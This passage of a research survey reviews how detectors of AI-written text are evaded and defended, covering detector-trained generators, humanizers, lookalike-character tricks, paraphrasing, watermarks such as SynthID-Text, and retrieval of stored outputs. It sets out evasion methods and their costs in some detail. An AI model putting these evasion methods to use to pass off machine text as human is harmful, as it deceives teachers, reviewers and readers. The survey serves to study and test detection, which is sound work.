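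The effect was even larger in Ranganath and Ramesh's experiment. They describe Binoculars as close to random chance after the attack, but its AUROC was 0.055, and reversing its scores would raise that to 0.945. By the AUROC ceiling, an AUROC that high requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.67 between the human and rewritten texts. The original machine texts' AUROC of 0.705 required a TV of only 0.23. Rewriting raised the texts' average perplexity under GPT-2 from 27 to 149, so a detector that looked for unusually predictable text missed them. A detector that also flagged unusually surprising text could catch many of them.

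In the same study, the crude trick of replacing letters with lookalike characters reduced average detection to 3.4%. The trick doesn't make the writing more human, and simple text clean-up can undo it.

In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) tried to make generated text more human by training models to prefer real BBC news articles to the models' own versions, without using a detector's score as the reward. One round of this training reduced Binoculars' F1 score on Llama's articles from 0.99 to 0.33. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that puts every text in the same class scores 0.33 on an even mix of human and generated text. The score of a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on Llama's original articles fell from 1.00 to 0.52.

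Yet the articles' overall style was no closer to human writing. Pedrotti and colleagues measured the gap with Pillai's trace, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a set of features separates two groups more clearly. It was 0.763 before training and 0.764 afterwards. When they chose training pairs that differed strongly in particular features, such as sentence length, it fell to 0.714. The training method may partly explain the remaining gap, because it rewards a model for making human articles more probable relative to its own, rather than for matching how often people write in each way.

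The results also depended on the kind of text. On scientific abstracts, the same training reduced the RoBERTa classifier's score only from 1.00 to 0.99.

### What evasion costs in quality

Training too hard against a detector ruins the text, a problem known as *over-optimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which Hardt and colleagues state as a warning that a measure stops being good once it becomes a goal. Nicks and colleagues varied how tightly they held a model to its original version while training it against RoBERTa-large, and asked GPT-4 whether the trained or the original model had written the more fluent text:

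| Constraint | Perplexity on human text | RoBERTa-large's AUROC | Trained model's text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 8.9 | 0.71 | 54.6% |
| Medium | 9.0 | 0.62 | 52.1% |
| Loose | 11.7 | 0.28 | 41.1% |

The model that wrote nonsense to fool GPTZero is a more extreme case. Under a tighter constraint, GPTZero's AUROC was already down to 0.16, and the text's perplexity was 9.5. Under the looser one, the AUROC fell only slightly further, to 0.06, but perplexity rose to 29.8 and the text lost nearly all its sense.

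With a reasonable constraint on the training, text quality fell only modestly, but people noticed. Nicks and colleagues showed raters 182 pairs of texts, each with one text from the original model and one from the model trained against Originality. The raters chose the original 61% of the time, although two raters judging the same pair disagreed in 40% of cases. In one sample, a trained model wrote that 0.47% of a university's students sought drug counselling and that the national average was 1,245.9 times higher, which would be about 586% of students. The original Llama 2 also made factual mistakes, so the standard was already low before training. After the same training, a version with 13 billion parameters evaded RoBERTa-large slightly better than the smaller one, and GPT-4 preferred its text 73% of the time. Starting with a better model may therefore offset some of the loss in quality.

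Ranganath and Ramesh's trained paraphraser lost more quality. A language model rated its writing 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. On an automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite implied each other, its paraphrases scored 0.32, compared with 0.97 for ordinary ones. A student could submit such a text and pass the detector, but the text might no longer make the original draft's argument. Ranganath and Ramesh present the method as a stress test rather than a way to produce equally good paraphrases.

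In *Residuals of Humanity*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) found a different kind of decline when their system, SHADE, trained a small Llama model to evade a detector modelled on a leading entry in a 2025 contest. The detector classified only 1 of the original model's 66 texts as human. After training, 65 passed, but the average text had shrunk from 551 words to 374 and become easier to read. The share of repeated three-word sequences rose from about 4% to 11%. Vocabulary also became less varied, even though shorter texts normally repeat fewer words. When full training included no penalty for moving away from the original model, the model repeated the same token endlessly.

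Shorter text also gives any detector less evidence, so part of SHADE's success might have come from writing less. Tommasel and Rodriguez did not ask people to judge the quality of the text. Simpler prose could suit some readers, but shorter text would be a problem for a student with a minimum word count.

Training a model to evade detectors can make its text easier for people to recognise. Pedrotti and colleagues asked people which article in each pair was machine-written, and took the majority vote of five raters. Accuracy rose from 52% before training to 70% afterwards for Llama, but fell from 79% to 65% for Google's Gemma. One of the articles Llama wrote after training contained the non-existent word "propenedly". Individual raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the accuracy figures are uncertain, but they are a reason not to treat detector scores as a measure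 of how human a text seems.

### Whether evasion transfers

An evader who trains against one detector may face another. Nicks and colleagues found that training against one detector also helped evade others that work similarly. Originality uses a model similar to RoBERTa, and training against RoBERTa-large reduced Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, nearly as low as training against Originality itself did. But the same training left Sapling's AUROC almost unchanged and raised GPTZero's slightly.

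Training against a simple predictability score had a similarly narrow effect. It cut that detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32, while RoBERTa-large's rose from 0.84 to 0.86. Nicks and colleagues suggest that training against a stronger detector, though harder, produces evasion that transfers better, because stronger detectors use features that any accurate detector would use. This fits most of their open-source results, but the pattern is based on a handful of models, and they excluded one detector as an outlier.

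Of the two detectors that Ranganath and Ramesh kept out of training, Binoculars was the more familiar. It measures predictability, as does Fast-DetectGPT, which was part of the training. Both used models from the GPT-2 era, so it isn't surprising that a program that fooled one also fooled the other. MAGE is a classifier trained on text from 27 language models, so its failure is better evidence of transfer. It still usually scored machine texts above human ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. A school using MAGE that accepted 5% false positives instead of 1% would catch 27% of the rewritten texts, but it would also accuse five times as many honest students.

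Transfer was weaker for SHADE. Tommasel and Rodriguez entered texts from two versions of their model in the 2026 ELOQUENT contest, whose detectors they couldn't use in training. The entries ranked sixth and seventh. The version that had fooled their own detector 98% of the time did slightly better than one that had fooled it 80% of the time. They conclude that the model may have learned to exploit their particular detector instead of features of human writing.

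RADAR, a detector that Hu and colleagues trained against a paraphraser, held up best against Pedrotti and colleagues' models. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 93% of the news articles Llama wrote before Pedrotti and colleagues trained it, and 62% after one round of training. When they chose the training pairs by their linguistic features, RADAR caught 32%. Another detector, LLM-DetectAIve, fell from 31% to less than 2% after either kind of training.

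Together these results suggest that a school could gain something by running a detector unlike the ones evaders train against. But evasion may still transfer to good commercial detectors. The humanizer that Karr and colleagues tested defeated both Pangram and GPTZero, and its developer may have trained it against those detectors, others, or none.

### Access to the detector

Nicks and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10,000 queries were enough for meaningful evasion, which typically cost less than $150 at the time for the commercial detectors they studied. Including training, the whole process cost a few hundred dollars.

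An evader can also reuse the scores. Nicks and colleagues trained a Llama chatbot on general-purpose texts that ChatGPT had written and RoBERTa-large had scored. They collected no scores for essays or for the chatbot's own writing, but RoBERTa-large's AUROC on the chatbot's essays still fell from 0.83 to 0.43. Training the chatbot on its own scored essays reduced the AUROC further, to 0.26. Someone could therefore buy one set of scores and share it with people who have never used the detector.

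Detector makers could give only "AI" or "human" verdicts instead of exact scores. An evader trains on pairs in which one text looks more human to the detector than the other, so a pair with two identical verdicts is useless. If a detector flags 90% of a model's texts, only 18% of random pairs get different verdicts, and the evader needs more than five times as many pairs as with exact scores. If it flags 99%, the share falls to about 2%, so the defence works best for detectors that are already good. But honest users also lose information. A teacher, for example, could no longer tell a borderline result from a confident one.

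A company could instead sell access only to schools and other trusted customers. Nicks and colleagues point out that this would inconvenience legitimate users and hurt sales to the public. Restricting access also wouldn't stop anyone from training against a substitute detector, as SHADE did, although SHADE's contest results show that success against the substitute may not carry over to the real one.

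Access to a detector is even more useful if a writer can check a text before submitting it. SHADE passed 65 times out of 66 by generating several versions of a text and testing them on the detector it had trained against. On a single try, it passed 39 times out of 66 (59%). Retrying alone wasn't enough, since the original model passed only once in 66 even with retries. Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser needed no retries, but its training had used thousands of scored texts. A student who can't query the school's detector can't select the version that passes, and may not know which detector the school uses.

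## A detector that adapts in turn

When researchers trained generators to evade detectors, they mostly left the detectors unchanged. In practice, a detector's maker can respond by training it on evasive text, rechecking old texts with a newer detector, or keeping evaders from using the detector.

### Keeping the discriminator

People who train a GAN usually want the generator and discard the discriminator. RADAR, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2023, reverses this. It trains a paraphraser and a detector against each other and keeps the detector. The training goes as follows:

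1. A language model continues the opening words of 160,000 human web texts, which produces a machine-written counterpart to each.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the machine texts. Its reward for each rewrite is the detector's estimate that a human wrote it.
3. The detector trains on the human texts, the machine texts and the rewrites. The last two each count half, so that human and machine text have equal weight.
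4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts.

Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on text from eight language models. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in the training, paraphrase that text. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Original machine text | Paraphrased machine text |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.627 |
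| Log rank (how high each token stands in a model's predictions) | 0.904 | 0.426 |
| Entropy (how uncertain a model is about each token) | 0.472 | 0.651 |

Paraphrasing sharply lowered the scores of the best older detectors but left RADAR's unchanged. RADAR scored slightly lower than they did on the original text, which Hu and colleagues describe as a trade-off. This trade-off was partly due to tuning, though. In a further test with one language model, giving machine text slightly more weight in training improved RADAR's scores on both original and paraphrased text.

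RADAR's detector also trained against a fairly weak paraphraser. At a GAN's ideal end point, the discriminator can only guess. RADAR's finished detector still scored 0.922 against its own paraphraser, so training had stopped far from that point.

RADAR has done less well in later tests. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared nine freely available detectors. RADAR had the highest AUROC on unaltered text, at 0.874, but it caught only 24% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, while Binoculars caught 74%. A detector can rank most pairs of texts correctly and still give a few human texts very high scores, so its user has to set a high threshold to avoid flagging them. When Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words and kept the same threshold, RADAR flagged 61% of the human ones.

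### Training on humanized text

A detector's maker can also train it on the output of the humanizers that people use. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) did this at Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector. They examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, sorted them by writing quality, and trained a detector on the output of the best ones.

The researchers ran the tools on both human and machine-written essays, and labelled each rewrite according to whether a human or a machine wrote the original. The detector therefore had to find signs of the original author that survived the rewriting, and couldn't simply treat every humanized text as machine-written. Humanized text made up less than 1% of the training set, although they repeated it 18 times to give it more influence.

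They then tested several detectors on student essays:

| Detector | Human essays flagged, default threshold | Humanized machine essays caught, default threshold | Humanized machine essays caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMAGE | 3.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Same design, no humanized training text | 0.27% | 73.1% | 95.7% |
| GPTZero | 1.5% | 34.5% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 5.4% | 29.7% | 28.2% |
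| RADAR | 51.9% | 79.3% | 5.1% |

Training on humanized text seems to help a great deal at the default threshold, but it also multiplies false positives by more than twelve. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays in a class are machine-written and humanized. The older version, trained without humanized text, would flag about 73 of them and 2 honest essays. DAMAGE would flag about 97 of them and 31 honest essays, so almost a quarter of the accused students would be innocent. When both versions are set to a 5% false positive rate, the extra training raises detection only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Lowering the older version's threshold would therefore have produced most of the gain seen at the default threshold.

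Including text from the worst humanizers in the training data raised the false positive rate to 6%. Some of these tools insert typos and nonsense, so a detector trained on their output may learn to associate bad writing with machines.

Pangram also retrains its detector on the detector's mistakes. The company runs the detector on a large collection of human text and picks out the passages wrongly flagged as machine-written. A language model then writes a counterpart to each passage, on the same topic and of similar length, and both go into the training set. According to Masrour and colleagues, this reduces false positives and improves detection.

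They also attacked their own detector. They collected humanized essays that it had missed and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite machine text in the same way. Without retraining, the detector still caught 93.2% of the rewrites at its default threshold. This attack was milder than the one by Nicks and colleagues, because GPT-4o was trained on a fixed set of essays that had evaded the detector and never received scores for its own rewrites. The attack also damaged the text. In a comparison of fluency, GPT-4o chose the rewrite over the original only 14% of the time.

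Masrour and colleagues left base-model text out of the training data because it is worse and few people use base models. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* notes that, according to Pangram's 2026 technical report, such text is outside the detector's scope. This gap may be why Pangram classified base-model text as human in Xu and colleagues' tests. It is not yet known whether Pangram could close the gap without flagging more human writers.

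### Cleaning up a text before scoring it

A detector can counter some evasion without being retrained. Shill and Nandi studied invisible characters and lookalike letters, which change the tokens a detector receives but not what a reader sees. Human texts can also contain such characters, for example after copying and pasting. When invisible characters were added, one predictability-based detector flagged 98% of human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. A simple clean-up program brought the rate back to 1%. It also restored detection of machine text, fully for invisible characters and mostly for lookalike letters.

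Cleaning up a text can't undo a change of wording. When a program replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. The share fell much less for detectors trained on labelled examples.

Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every incoming text before scoring it, since an evader can't control what the detector's paraphraser will write. This made detection worse. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser replaced much of the evidence about the original author with its own style.

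### The ELOQUENT contest

ELOQUENT is a yearly research contest in which some teams produce machine text and others try to detect it. Its results are a rare measurement of the arms race over time. The best entry fooled the detectors at a rate of 0.049 in 2024 and 0.654 in 2025.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, attribute the jump to better prompting and rewriting, since the same generators were available in both years. But the contest rules also changed. The 2024 contest used the easiest version of the detection task, while in 2025 the detectors had to judge each text on its own, so the two figures may exaggerate how much the evaders improved.

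Galat and Rizoiu tested whether a retrained detector could catch texts written with the 2025 winner's method. They produced 1,320 texts with four generators, using plain prompts and four methods of evasion. A classifier trained on the 2025 contest's data classified as human 99% of the texts that Claude Opus 4.7 had written with the winning method. A detector retrained on the new texts missed only 2.5%, even though its training had left out the genre being tested. Another version, trained on parts of the winning method but not the full combination, missed 1.5%. The retrained detector wrongly flagged at most 4% of human texts.

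However, Galat and Rizoiu report that after the detector was retrained, the winning method made Claude's text easier to detect than plain prompting did. The rate of fooling the detector was 0.71 lower with the method. If that rate was 0.025 with the method, it must have been about 0.74 without it. The retrained detector had apparently learned to recognise the evasion method much better than it recognised Claude.

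They next asked Claude to write in an unusual literary register. The most successful version fooled a retrained detector 80% of the time on 20 new topics. They then added about 1,000 passages from old books to the detector's human training texts to make the register familiar, but the rate rose to 85%. It isn't clear how much the register contributed, because plain Claude text also seems to have often fooled a similar detector.

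Three detectors trained only on the 2025 contest's data did much better on this register, missing 19% of the texts on average. A combination of old and retrained detectors would have caught most of these texts. But both kinds missed most texts written in an unusual narrative form. The detector retrained with old books missed 65%, and the other three missed at least 97%. This form suits stories better than arguments. On a topic that called for an essay in music criticism, the retrained detector caught all 14 attempts.

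Galat and Rizoiu gave Claude human passages from the detectors' training data and told it to match their style, but the retrained detectors missed fewer than 1% of the results. The texts in the experiment that fooled the detectors were unlike anything in the training data, human or machine. A high rate of fooling detectors in this experiment is therefore poor evidence for premise 3, that machine text is becoming indistinguishable from human text.

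Galat and Rizoiu's entries took the first five places in the 2026 contest. The contest ranked entries by a mean score, where lower is better, so the winner's 0.144 can't be added to the series from 2024 and 2025. An entry named after the 2025 method came third, and one named after the literary register came ninth. The literary register had done far better against the retrained detector. The makers of the contest's detectors probably hadn't retrained them on the 2025 method, or had done so less effectively.

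### Checking old texts again

As Templeton pointed out, an author can't revise a text after submitting it, but the detector's maker can still improve the detector and test the text again. In Galat and Rizoiu's experiment, the older classifier missed almost all of the Claude texts, and the retrained detector caught almost all of the same texts. A student who submitted such a text in 2025 could have passed the first check and failed a second one a year later.

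A later check is useful only if someone has kept the text and can still act on the result. A university may be able to reopen a case of misconduct, but a fake product review will already have misled its readers. Karr and colleagues warn that schools must also follow data protection rules before uploading students' confidential work to outside services.

Nor is a newer detector better on every text. In the ELOQUENT experiment, retraining helped with the 2025 method, but the detectors without that training were much better at catching the literary register. A school could run both old and new detectors, at the cost of more false accusations. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of honest essays, and their errors are independent, then together they flag

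1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of honest essays. Real detectors often make the same errors, which would lower the figure, but it would also mean that the extra detectors added less information.

A second check can also leave doubt about who wrote a text. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of unmodified abstracts published from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, although neither had flagged any from 2013 to 2015. Some of the recent authors probably used AI, but nobody recorded which ones. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. The difference could reflect researchers' habits or a detector that mistakes the prose of some fields for machine text, and running the detector again wouldn't show which.

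If a machine-generated text has no detectable difference from human writing, a better detector won't find one later. Rescanning exploits weaknesses in the evader's method, so it counters premise 2 but not premise 3.

### Private and frequently updated detectors

A detector's maker can withhold the scores that evaders train on by never letting the public use the detector. Updating it frequently makes old scores less useful, and can make the maker the second mover in the game that Zrnic and colleagues describe.

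Keeping a detector's inner workings secret doesn't sufficiently protect it if its scores are for sale. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, describe an earlier attack, GradEscape, in which an attacker can query a private detector, build a copy from its outputs and train a paraphraser against the copy. The paraphraser evaded commercial detectors in actual use.

Evaders can also test their texts on substitute detectors, as SHADE did with a single one. Galat and Rizoiu, who finished ahead of SHADE in the 2026 ELOQUENT contest, selected their winning texts using eight detectors of their own. The result suggests that hiding a detector helps less when an evader can test a text on many different substitutes, though the two teams also used different generators and writing methods.

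In Karr and colleagues' August 2026 study, one humanizer defeated Pangram and GPTZero. Wang and colleagues analysed a public ranking from October 2026, in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. On average, the detectors gave text from the brand that had defeated Pangram and GPTZero only a 13% probability of being human. Frequent updates may have helped the detectors catch up, but the texts, the settings and the version of the humanizer may also have differed.

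Even if they had caught up with that product, they hadn't caught up with most humanizers. Text from nine of the 11 humanizers received an average human probability of at least 60%, and text from the most successful reached 96%. But the humanizers also made documents less accurate. Each one changed or dropped a number, a name or quoted wording in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. Many of the altered quotations were sample phrases rather than anyone's actual words, but even without counting quotations, 10 of the 11 tools altered numbers or names in at least 20% of the documents.

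Secrecy and updates also make a detector harder to check. Independent researchers can't measure the false positive rate of a detector they can't use, even if an accused student asks them to. If the detector changes every few months, a published test may describe a version schools no longer use. For example, Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2, but Pangram 4 was in use by October.

### How accurate detectors are now

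Commercial detectors can be very accurate on unaltered model-written text. Jabarian and Imas had four leading models of 2025 write passages to match human ones, then tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality and an open RoBERTa classifier. Pangram made almost no errors, did only slightly worse on short passages, and was the only detector of the four that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much machine text. GPTZero had fewer false positives than Originality but a worse AUROC. Both struggled with humanized text and with passages under 50 words. The RoBERTa classifier was too inaccurate for high-stakes use.

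*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found Pangram more accurate than GPTZero. Averaged over five kinds of writing and eight language models, Pangram was right 98.2% of the time and GPTZero 90.9%.

Results get much worse when a model rewrites something a person wrote. Perrone and Romano's benchmark, published in July 2026, contains 1,800 human texts and three machine versions of each. In one, a model writes a new text on the same topic. In another, the same model rewrites that new text. In the third, it rewrites the human original. These are the shares that three open detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate:

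| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91.2% | 93.5% | 66.8% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by it | 78.3% | 83.0% | 64.6% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% | 12.2% |

Rewriting alone can't explain the bottom row, because the detectors still caught most of the machine text that a model had rewritten. The text's human origin probably helped hide the machine's part in it. But the models also changed the human texts more than the machine texts, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The generators were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots.

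Pangram is more sensitive to this kind of rewriting. In Karr and colleagues' study, it flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that a model had only polished, compared with 49% for GPTZero. Whether these flags are correct depends on the rules. If a university allows students to polish their own writing with AI, the low rates in the bottom row of the table are desirable, and Pangram's high rate leads to false accusations.

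Pangram seems to respond to wording much more than to the origin of the ideas. In a test reported in *IdeaLens* (2026), researchers extracted and paraphrased outlines of 500 documents labelled as human and 500 labelled as AI. Pangram 4 classified almost all the outlines as AI, including those of human documents. IdeaLens, a detector that looks for signs of AI in the ideas, could still tell the two groups apart. Such a detector could matter in an arms race, because a humanizer that changes only the wording would leave those signs in place.

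Detectors may also benefit from progress in language models. Wang and colleagues had an open humanizer rewrite AI drafts of American government texts, then asked the general-purpose model Jev who had produced each text. Jev distinguished the humanized texts from the human originals with an AUROC of 0.86, while four purpose-built detectors, including Binoculars and RADAR, scored between 0.65 and 0.69. At a 5% false positive rate, Jev still missed 43% of the humanized texts.

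### When paraphrasing backfires

In 2023, researchers treated paraphrasing as the standard way to defeat a detector. More recent tests suggest that paraphrasing machine text with a program that hasn't been trained to evade detectors can make the text easier to recognise.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, had a small language model rewrite ChatGPT's answers to make them sound more human. They scored the results with five classifiers on two collections of questions. Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons. The researchers write that it never lowered detectability, but their table contains one exception. Heavier rewriting lowered the AUROC in eight of the ten. They suggest that the light rewrite added the small model's patterns to ChatGPT's.

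Shill and Nandi found that a widely used paraphraser from 2023 raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors they tested, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while the share of machine texts it caught at that rate fell from 74% to 68%.

The AUROC can rise while the detector catches fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold, because paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike. Suppose most machine texts score far above the threshold and the rest score like human writing. If paraphrasing moves them all towards the threshold, the hardest cases now score higher than most human texts, which improves the AUROC. But some of the easy cases drop just below the threshold. A school that acts on that threshold would catch fewer cheats, even though the detector ranks texts better.

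Binoculars also flagged more human passages after the paraphraser rewrote them, 14% instead of 1%. A student who runs an honest essay through a paraphraser to improve the English could therefore be accused of having AI write it.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the texts researchers chose. Even before humanizing, Pangram missed a larger share of AI text in Karr and colleagues' study than in Jabarian and Imas's earlier one. But two of the three kinds of rewrite in Karr and colleagues' study started from a human abstract. When the model wrote new abstracts from the articles alone, Pangram missed only 2.7% of them, much closer to the earlier result.

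The two studies also used different humanizers. Because detectors and humanizers both keep changing, a result for one pair is weak evidence of how another will perform a month later.

Which model wrote the text can also matter more than the method of evasion. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but scored an AUROC of 0.43 on text from MPT, an older model. That gap is about three times the drop in AUROC caused by the most effective attack they tried on Binoculars. Text length also matters for some detectors. Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of longer machine texts but 32% of those cut to 50 words.

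Researchers also set thresholds differently. Jabarian and Imas report results at the threshold that best separated human from machine text in their own sample. This tends to overstate a detector's accuracy, although Pangram did equally well at thresholds fixed in advance. Perrone and Romano set the threshold to allow 1% false positives. At that threshold, Fast-DetectGPT caught less than a third of the rewritten human text in their benchmark, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.87 on that text.

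Commercial interest doesn't explain the overall pattern of results, though it could bias some of them. Masrour and colleagues work for Pangram, which sells a detector, and they report excellent results for it. But Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, also found the detector excellent. Karr and colleagues, who thank Pangram for access to the detector, published the most damaging result about it.

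## Detection with the model maker's help

The detectors described so far look for differences from human writing that a generator leaves by accident. A generator's maker can create a difference on purpose by adding a watermark. The maker can also save everything the generator writes and search that text for a match. Both methods can work even if machine text becomes as humanlike as premise 3 predicts. But evaders can attack these methods too, and the methods cover only generators whose makers take part.

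### The green-list watermark

A model usually has several reasonable options for the next token. A watermark pushes it towards some of them, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple way to do this. For each new token, a program takes these steps:

1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key to produce a number.
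2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and preceding token always give the same lists.
3. It multiplies the odds of a green token by a fixed factor, such as 7.4.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

If green and red tokens were equally likely before, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. The method has little effect when only one token makes sense. After "Barack", the token "Obama" might have a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%. A stricter version of the method bans red tokens altogether, which would make "Obama" impossible about half the time.

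A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, without running the language model. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing about the lists should pick green tokens about that often. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 130 of the tokens are green. Then

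z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

By the usual bell-curve approximation, chance would produce a score this high about once in 90,000 human texts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 200-token texts generated by a small open model. The texts contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, and with a threshold of z = 4 they detected 98.4% of the texts. The expected false positive rate at that threshold is 0.003%, below the 0.01% limit Feizi proposed as acceptable.

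This false positive rate is calculated from the random split, not from a sample of human writing. A trained classifier may mistake a second-language writer's plain style for a machine's, but random lists don't favour any style. Repetition is an exception, because if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

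### SynthID-Text

The green list slightly changes how a model writes. Suppose a model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%, and each is equally likely to be green or red. If both have the same colour, their chances stay the same. If only the likely token is green, its chance rises to 98.5%, and if only the unlikely one is green, the likely token's chance falls to 55%. Averaged over all possible colourings, the likely token's chance is 83%.

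Google's SynthID-Text avoids this shift, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and holds a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. Candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

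In a tournament with one round and two candidates, drawn from the same 90% and 10% tokens, the likely token wins 99% of the time when it has the higher score, because it loses only if both draws produce the other token. When it has the lower score, it wins only if both draws produce it, which happens 81% of the time. When the scores are equal, it wins 90% of the time. Averaged over all possible keys, its chance is still exactly 90%.

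The winner is nevertheless more likely than other tokens to have a score of 1. If the two draws produce different tokens, the winner has a score of 1 unless both scored 0, so the chance is 3/4. If they produce the same token, the chance is only 1/2. Therefore

share of winners scoring 1 = 3/4 − C/4

where C is the chance that both draws produce the same token. The share is 54.5% in this example and 62.5% when two tokens are equally likely. In text written without the key it is 50%, so a detector with the key can look for the excess.

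SynthID-Text typically uses 30 rounds, each with its own scores, to get more evidence from each token. Later rounds add less evidence because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice of token. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this happens with every watermark applied in layers like this, and finds that weakening the signal in each layer can make the whole watermark easier to detect.

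Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and ordinary answers from Google's Gemini chatbot in a live test. Users' thumbs-up rates for the two groups differed by 0.01%, which is well within chance. A small drawback of the watermark is that it makes a model's answers to the same question less varied.

### Why better imitation does not remove the mark

Suppose a model has learned to write exactly like people, so the total variation distance (TV) between its text and human text is zero. Its maker then adds a one-round tournament watermark, and the model chooses between two equally likely tokens 200 times in each text. Without the key, someone with one such text can only guess who wrote it, because the watermark leaves the average over keys unchanged. Someone with the key expects about 125 scores of 1 in the model's text and 100 in a person's. Flagging every text with at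 least 117 scores of 1 would catch about 89% of the model's texts and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones.

This is consistent with the limit on AUROC. For a detector with the key, the relevant distance is between human writing and text produced with that key, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this distance can be close to 1. Training can bring a model's probabilities closer to those of human writing, but the program adds the watermark later, when it draws the tokens. So even if Premise 3 is true, the strong conclusion that detection becomes impossible could still be false for any model whose maker adds a watermark.

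### Searching the maker's records

A company can also detect its model's text by storing every response the model gives and letting people submit a text for comparison. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes this method. A program finds the most similar stored response and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, so it should still resemble the stored response.

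"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" describes tests with DIPPER, a paraphraser built for the study that can reword and reorder whole paragraphs. On answers from GPT-2, heavy paraphrasing reduced detection of a green-list watermark from 100% to 55.8% at a 1% false positive rate. A search of 3,000 stored answers still caught 97.8% of the paraphrased answers.

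The search gets harder as the collection grows, because more human texts will resemble something in it by chance. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged a collection from one million to 15 million passages, detection of paraphrases fell from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style passages, but only from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of books. A popular chatbot may answer millions of prompts a day, so 15 million responses could be only a few days' output. The search also works poorly on short texts, and caught fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when the text being checked was 20 tokens long.

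Krishna and colleagues point out that this method doesn't depend on how well a model writes, because even a perfect imitation of human prose would match its stored copy.

The main drawback is privacy, because the company has to keep every response, including answers to personal questions. Even a search that returns only "match" or "no match" can reveal something about a private conversation, since someone could guess its content and submit the guess as a test. Storage is less of an obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's responses would need about five terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk.

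### Repeated paraphrasing

Sadasivan and colleagues used a program to paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, then paraphrase the results, for up to five rounds. This cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

Paraphrasing the text once barely reduced the accuracy of searching stored outputs, but paraphrasing it five times reduced accuracy from 100% to below 60%. The collection contained only 1,000 machine-written passages, so a search of a real chatbot's larger records might be less accurate.

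Paraphrasing preserved much of the text's quality. Human raters gave 89% of DIPPER's paraphrases one of the top two marks out of five for grammar or text quality, and 70% for preserving the content. A language model answered questions about the paraphrased passages nearly as accurately as questions about the originals. But only 35% of the paraphrases got a perfect score, so an evader who needed exact wording would have to check them.

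Paraphrasing works against watermarks because it replaces green tokens with words chosen without the key. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on detection applies to paraphrases. If paraphrases match human writing exactly, a watermark detector can't flag them more often than it flags human writing. But a paraphrase can seem human to a reader and still contain more green tokens than human writing would. In that case, the total variation distance (TV) between paraphrases and human writing is still large, and the limit doesn't rule out detection.

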